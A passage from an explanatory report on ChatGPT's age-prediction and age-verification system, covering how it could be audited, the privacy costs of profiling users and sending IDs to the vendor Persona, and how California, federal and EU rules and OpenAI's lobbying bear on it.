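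The auditor would measure speed separately, by recording what share of minors with false birth dates the system has moved to the under-18 experience after one day, one week and two weeks. The auditor would also count how many it later moves back by mistake. For age verification, the auditor would need to know how many people start the check, how many give up or are ineligible, and how often a 17-year-old passes with only a selfie.

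Finally, the auditor would send identical prompts in the same week to accounts in the adult version, accounts in the teen version, and accounts under the intermediate protections that OpenAI described to Axios.

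## What privacy and the law require

The people in such an audit would have agreed to take part, but OpenAI runs age prediction on adults' and teenagers' accounts without asking, unless the owner has already proved their age.

### Profiling adults to find minors

To find minors who gave a false birth date, OpenAI also has to analyse how adults use ChatGPT. The times of day when someone is active reveal little about them, but the topics they discuss can reveal a great deal, because people ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces.

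OpenAI could argue that predicting age requires no new information from the user. The company already stores conversations so that people can return to them, and it describes the signal it uses as the "general topics" people talk about. Recording that an account is often used for schoolwork is less intrusive than having someone read the essays.

That is a reasonable defence of the data the model uses. But the model's estimate is itself new personal information, which may be wrong, and OpenAI's help page sets no limit on how long the company keeps it. EPIC's *SB 976 Hearing Comment* (2025), an American privacy group's submission to California's attorney general, argues that companies should use personal data only as far as strictly necessary to tell adults from minors, and that age checks must not feed commercial surveillance. OpenAI also uses the estimate to keep advertisements away from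 minors, which benefits them but goes beyond choosing the right safety rules.

### Giving Persona a face or an ID

To get the adult version back, the teacher has to give a selfie or an identity document to a company called Persona. In February 2026, three security researchers found nearly 2,500 files of Persona's code on a publicly accessible server. According to *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers counted 269 kinds of check in the code. Some compared faces with watchlists, and others searched for "adverse media" on subjects such as terrorism and espionage. The researchers also suspected a connection with government intelligence programmes.

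Persona replied that the files were a readable version of code that every user's browser already downloads. Harris (2026), the company's director of security, wrote in *Post-incident review* that they came from a test environment with no customer data. Persona shut that environment down 24 minutes after its security team learned of the problem. Harris admitted that Persona had no clear rule against exposing such files. An engineer had also named the server "onyx", which was also the name of an unrelated product once used by US immigration authorities. Persona said in a statement added to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026) that no customer uses all 269 checks and that the company works with no federal agency.

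The researchers' findings are evidence of what Persona's software can do, but do not establish that anyone's passport leaked or that ChatGPT users go through the watchlist checks. OpenAI describes only reading the date of birth and comparing the selfie with the ID. It could clarify whether users go through the watchlist checks by publishing a list of the checks it has switched on.

OpenAI also partly decides how long Persona keeps the images, since Persona says its customers control deletion. OpenAI now promises deletion within seven days. But PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that in February the researchers were asking about a mismatch between OpenAI's stated policy of keeping biometric data for one year and a three-year cap in Persona's code. The cap may be the longest period any customer can choose. The one-year policy is harder to reconcile with the seven-day promise, unless OpenAI has since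 shortened the period or the two figures cover different data.

In 2025, hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 users of Discord, a chat platform. Discord said the hackers had attacked 5CA, an outside contractor, and that the breach affected only people who had contacted its support or safety teams. Persona was not involved. But any system that sends people with age-check problems to customer support carries a similar risk, because copies of their documents may end up outside the main process.

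### Refusing the estimate, and the cost of the alternative

Users cannot turn off age prediction. Adults can avoid it by verifying their age, but this requires a selfie or an ID, which someone who objects to being analysed may like even less. Objecting by email is less intrusive, but on its help page OpenAI neither promises to stop the analysis nor explains how it decides on objections. The setting that keeps conversations out of model training is separate and does not turn off age prediction.

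Checking everyone's ID would avoid the profiling but expose far more people to the other risk. In the earlier example of a billion weekly users, if 2 percent of adults were misclassified as under 18, 18 million adults would have a reason to go to Persona. A universal check would send all 900 million adults there. Prediction therefore lets 49 in 50 adults skip the document check, but it profiles all of them, which is a milder intrusion.

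That is probably a good exchange for most people, because a thief can use a stolen passport scan for years, while a wrong guess about someone's age does little harm outside ChatGPT. It is a worse one for people who confide in the chatbot and don't want the company to draw conclusions from what they discuss.

Methods less intrusive than either may be possible. A phone could send an app only the fact that its owner is an adult, or a cryptographic proof could confirm this without revealing a name or birth date. California will soon require a version of the phone method.

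### Rules that depend on what a company knows

Six sets of rules matter most for ChatGPT's age system. They differ in whether a company must find out a user's age or only act on what it knows.

| Rule | Does it require an age check? | Does an estimate count? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California's companion-chatbot law | No | Only if it amounts to knowledge that a user is a minor | In force, but its duties towards minors are due to end on 1 January 2027 |
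| AB 1043, California's age-signal law | Apps must request an age bracket from the device or app store | Only if it is strong enough to outweigh that signal | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 1119, California's law on children and chatbots | Yes, unless the company protects every user as a child | Yes, as a fallback | Signed; main protections start on 1 July 2027 |
| Draft regulations under SB 976, California's law on addictive feeds | Yes, for the services that law covers | Yes, if the method is reasonably effective and testable | Not final |
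| COPPA, the federal children's privacy law | No, for a general service such as ChatGPT | Only if it amounts to knowledge that a user is under 13 | In force |
| GDPR, the EU's data-protection law | No general requirement | It may, if the processing is lawful and proportionate | In force |

SB 243 requires chatbot companies to remind minors to take breaks and to take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from them. CalMatters (2025) named ChatGPT among the products the bill would cover. But the statute, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, applies these duties only to a user "that the operator knows is a minor". If a 15-year-old enters a 1998 birth date, OpenAI doesn't know the user is a minor, at least until its model flags the account.

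Whether the flag gives OpenAI that knowledge probably depends on the probability the model assigns. With the hypothetical threshold of 20 percent, an account just above it is about four times as likely to belong to an adult as to a minor. Moving the account to the teen version is a precaution, and OpenAI could fairly deny knowing that the owner was a child. At 95 percent, the denial would be much weaker, especially if the company had already emailed the owner that the account now had teen protections.

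California's general privacy law restricts the sale of children's data when a business has actual knowledge of their age. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a business that wilfully disregards a consumer's age counts as having that knowledge. A company that ignored a confident age estimate might therefore be treated as knowing the user's age. A company that had never built an age-estimation model would have less information to disregard, so rules based on knowledge can discourage companies from finding out how old their users are.

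### What changes in California in 2027

From 1 January 2027, AB 1043 will give companies another way to know a user's age. Whoever sets up a phone or computer will enter the user's age or birth date. The operating system or app store will then send apps one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or 18 and over. The law treats an app developer who receives this signal as knowing the user's age range.

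Nobody has to check the birth date, so the signal is only the age stated on the device. *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, a guide from the law firm Kelley Drye, contrasts this with the app-store laws in Utah and Texas, which require verification. If the 15-year-old's mother set up his phone with his real birth date, the signal would identify him as a minor without any analysis of his conversations. If he set it up himself, the signal might give the same false age he gave OpenAI.

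The law lets a company disregard the signal if it has "clear and convincing information" of a different age, according to LexBlog. In court, similar wording usually means highly probable. The teacher's estimate of 43 percent is well below that, so an adult signal from her phone might help her. OpenAI could perhaps still be more cautious than the law requires. The 15-year-old's false signal would also stand unless the evidence against it was strong.

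Newsom signed AB 1856, which amends the law, in September 2026. CalMatters' bill tracker describes a change that would limit the presumed knowledge of a user's age to the device that sent the signal. This would make sense for a shared family computer, but it could also mean that a signal from a teenager's phone would not establish their age when they logged in on a laptop. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objects to the presumption itself, arguing that age signals can create many of the same censorship problems as mandatory age verification.

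SB 1119 goes further and removes most of the advantage a chatbot company gets from not knowing a user's age. Newsom signed the bill, officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company can either determine a user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. To determine age, it uses the AB 1043 signal first and, if that is impossible, the "reasonable" determination allowed under SB 976.

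The second option would be very restrictive for ChatGPT. From July 2027, a child's account must by default have no push notifications and be limited to one hour per session and two hours a day. Memory of past conversations must also be off by default, though companies may leave it on for users aged 16 and 17 if they add effective safeguards. Only a parent can change these settings. An adult wrongly treated as a minor would lose more than she does now. If OpenAI applied the defaults to the teacher's account, she could use ChatGPT for only two hours a day until she proved her age, since she has no linked parent to lift the limit.

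The act could also make it more expensive for the company to mistake a minor for an adult. It defines a child by actual age, regardless of how the account is classified, and contains no explicit defence for a company whose reasonable determination was wrong. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can sue over actual harm caused by violations of some of the main protections.

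The timetable also appears to leave a six-month gap. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so SB 1119 would delete SB 243's special duties towards minors then, but the replacement protections don't start until 1 July. In between, the general duty to have a protocol for suicidal users remains, but California's chatbot laws appear not to require break reminders for minors or measures against sexual content.

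### How good an estimate would have to be

The draft regulations under SB 976 matter for ChatGPT because of the fallback in SB 1119, even though the state wrote them for social-media feeds. The California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act Regulations* lists behavioural patterns and metadata among the acceptable kinds of evidence. Under the draft, companies could not rely on a stated age or make a government ID the only method. Age prediction with an optional selfie fits these requirements well.

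OpenAI's model might not perform well enough to satisfy the draft. The draft's example of how a company could demonstrate accuracy allows at most 1 percent of minors aged 8 to 13 to pass as adults, 2 percent at 14 and 15, 8 percent at 16, and 15 percent at 17. If a service had equal numbers of users at each age from 13 to 17, those maximums would average 5.6 percent, less than half of the 12 percent reported for OpenAI's model. A model with an overall rate of 12 percent could meet them only if at least 57 percent of the minors were 17. The draft's figures are not a legal limit, and OpenAI's current rate may be different.

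OpenAI says it can take up to two weeks to estimate the age of a new account's user, but under the draft an inconclusive result cannot justify treating someone as an adult. A company would also have to consider everything it knows about the user, including inferences from their activity. It would find it difficult to defend waiting a week to act on an account whose owner keeps saying they are 13.

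The draft would also help adults wrongly classified as minors by giving every user the right to appeal and to receive a written explanation of the decision. OpenAI currently offers verification only to eligible accounts. The company could use age-check data for no other purpose and would have to delete it once it was no longer needed for compliance. OpenAI now stores the birth date or age estimate from Persona under its general privacy policy, and it might have to change that practice.

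EPIC's *SB 976 Rulemaking Comments* (2026) welcome the draft as protecting both privacy and speech. The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, but officials were still reviewing public comments in late November, according to the California Department of Justice's official page on the process, *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). Another state office then has up to 30 working days to review the rules, so the state could easily miss the deadline.

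SB 1119 will also require OpenAI to publish a high-level description of how it identifies likely children and what it does when it finds one. Independent auditors must examine the company's compliance by 2029 and every two years after that, and the company must post a summary of their findings. The act does not require the summary to include error rates.

### Federal law and Europe

There is less pressure at the federal level. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into AI chatbots and minors on 11 September 2025, five days before OpenAI announced its plan for age prediction. The inquiry seeks information about possible harm to children and teenagers, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025), but it doesn't require age checks. The Kids Online Safety Act was still a bill in November 2026, when a coalition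 of 45 attorneys general renewed its support for the Senate version, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Reaffirms Support for Federal Legislation to Protect Kids Online* (2026).

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) binds companies but protects only children under 13. A general service needs a parent's consent to collect a child's personal information once it has actual knowledge that the child is under 13. OpenAI's model estimates only whether someone is under 18, so its result does not distinguish a 12-year-old from a 17-year-old. AB 1043's signal will make that distinction, and a company that receives an "under 13" signal in California will find it hard to claim under COPPA that it lacked actual knowledge.

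In the EU, the main question is whether the profiling is justified. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people object when a company processes their data on the basis of its own "legitimate interests". The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. If OpenAI relies on that basis, a European who emails its privacy team to object is exercising a legal right. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in February 2025 that age assurance must be "the least intrusive possible". That standard favours prediction over checking everyone's ID, but it might favour a simple device signal over both.

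Italy has pressed OpenAI about users' ages for longer than most countries. In 2023 its data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month, partly because nothing kept children under 13 from using it. This may help explain why OpenAI's age checks are stricter in Italy.

### OpenAI's lobbying

OpenAI has campaigned for some of these rules and against others. It supported AB 1043, as did Meta, Google and Snap, according to The Record's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws*. In 2025 its lobbyists opposed another chatbot bill, which Common Sense Media had co-sponsored and Newsom vetoed that October, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. In January 2026 the two organisations dropped their competing ballot measures and backed a joint one that would have required age assurance. Common Sense Media still published its harsh assessment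 of ChatGPT nine months later.

By August, OpenAI was urging Newsom to sign SB 1119. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) put determining a user's age first among the requirements the company supported. OpenAI had a commercial reason to support it, since it had already built an age system and some smaller competitors would have to start from nothing. OpenAI did not get everything it wanted, because the law turns memory off by default for those under 16. The company's letter to the governor called memory "integral" to a safe experience for teenagers (OpenAI, 2026).

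Shortly before the bill passed, legislators narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue. Altman had reportedly tried to contact Newsom about the bill, but a person familiar with the matter told Gizmodo that the two did not speak directly that week. It is unclear whether Altman influenced the change.
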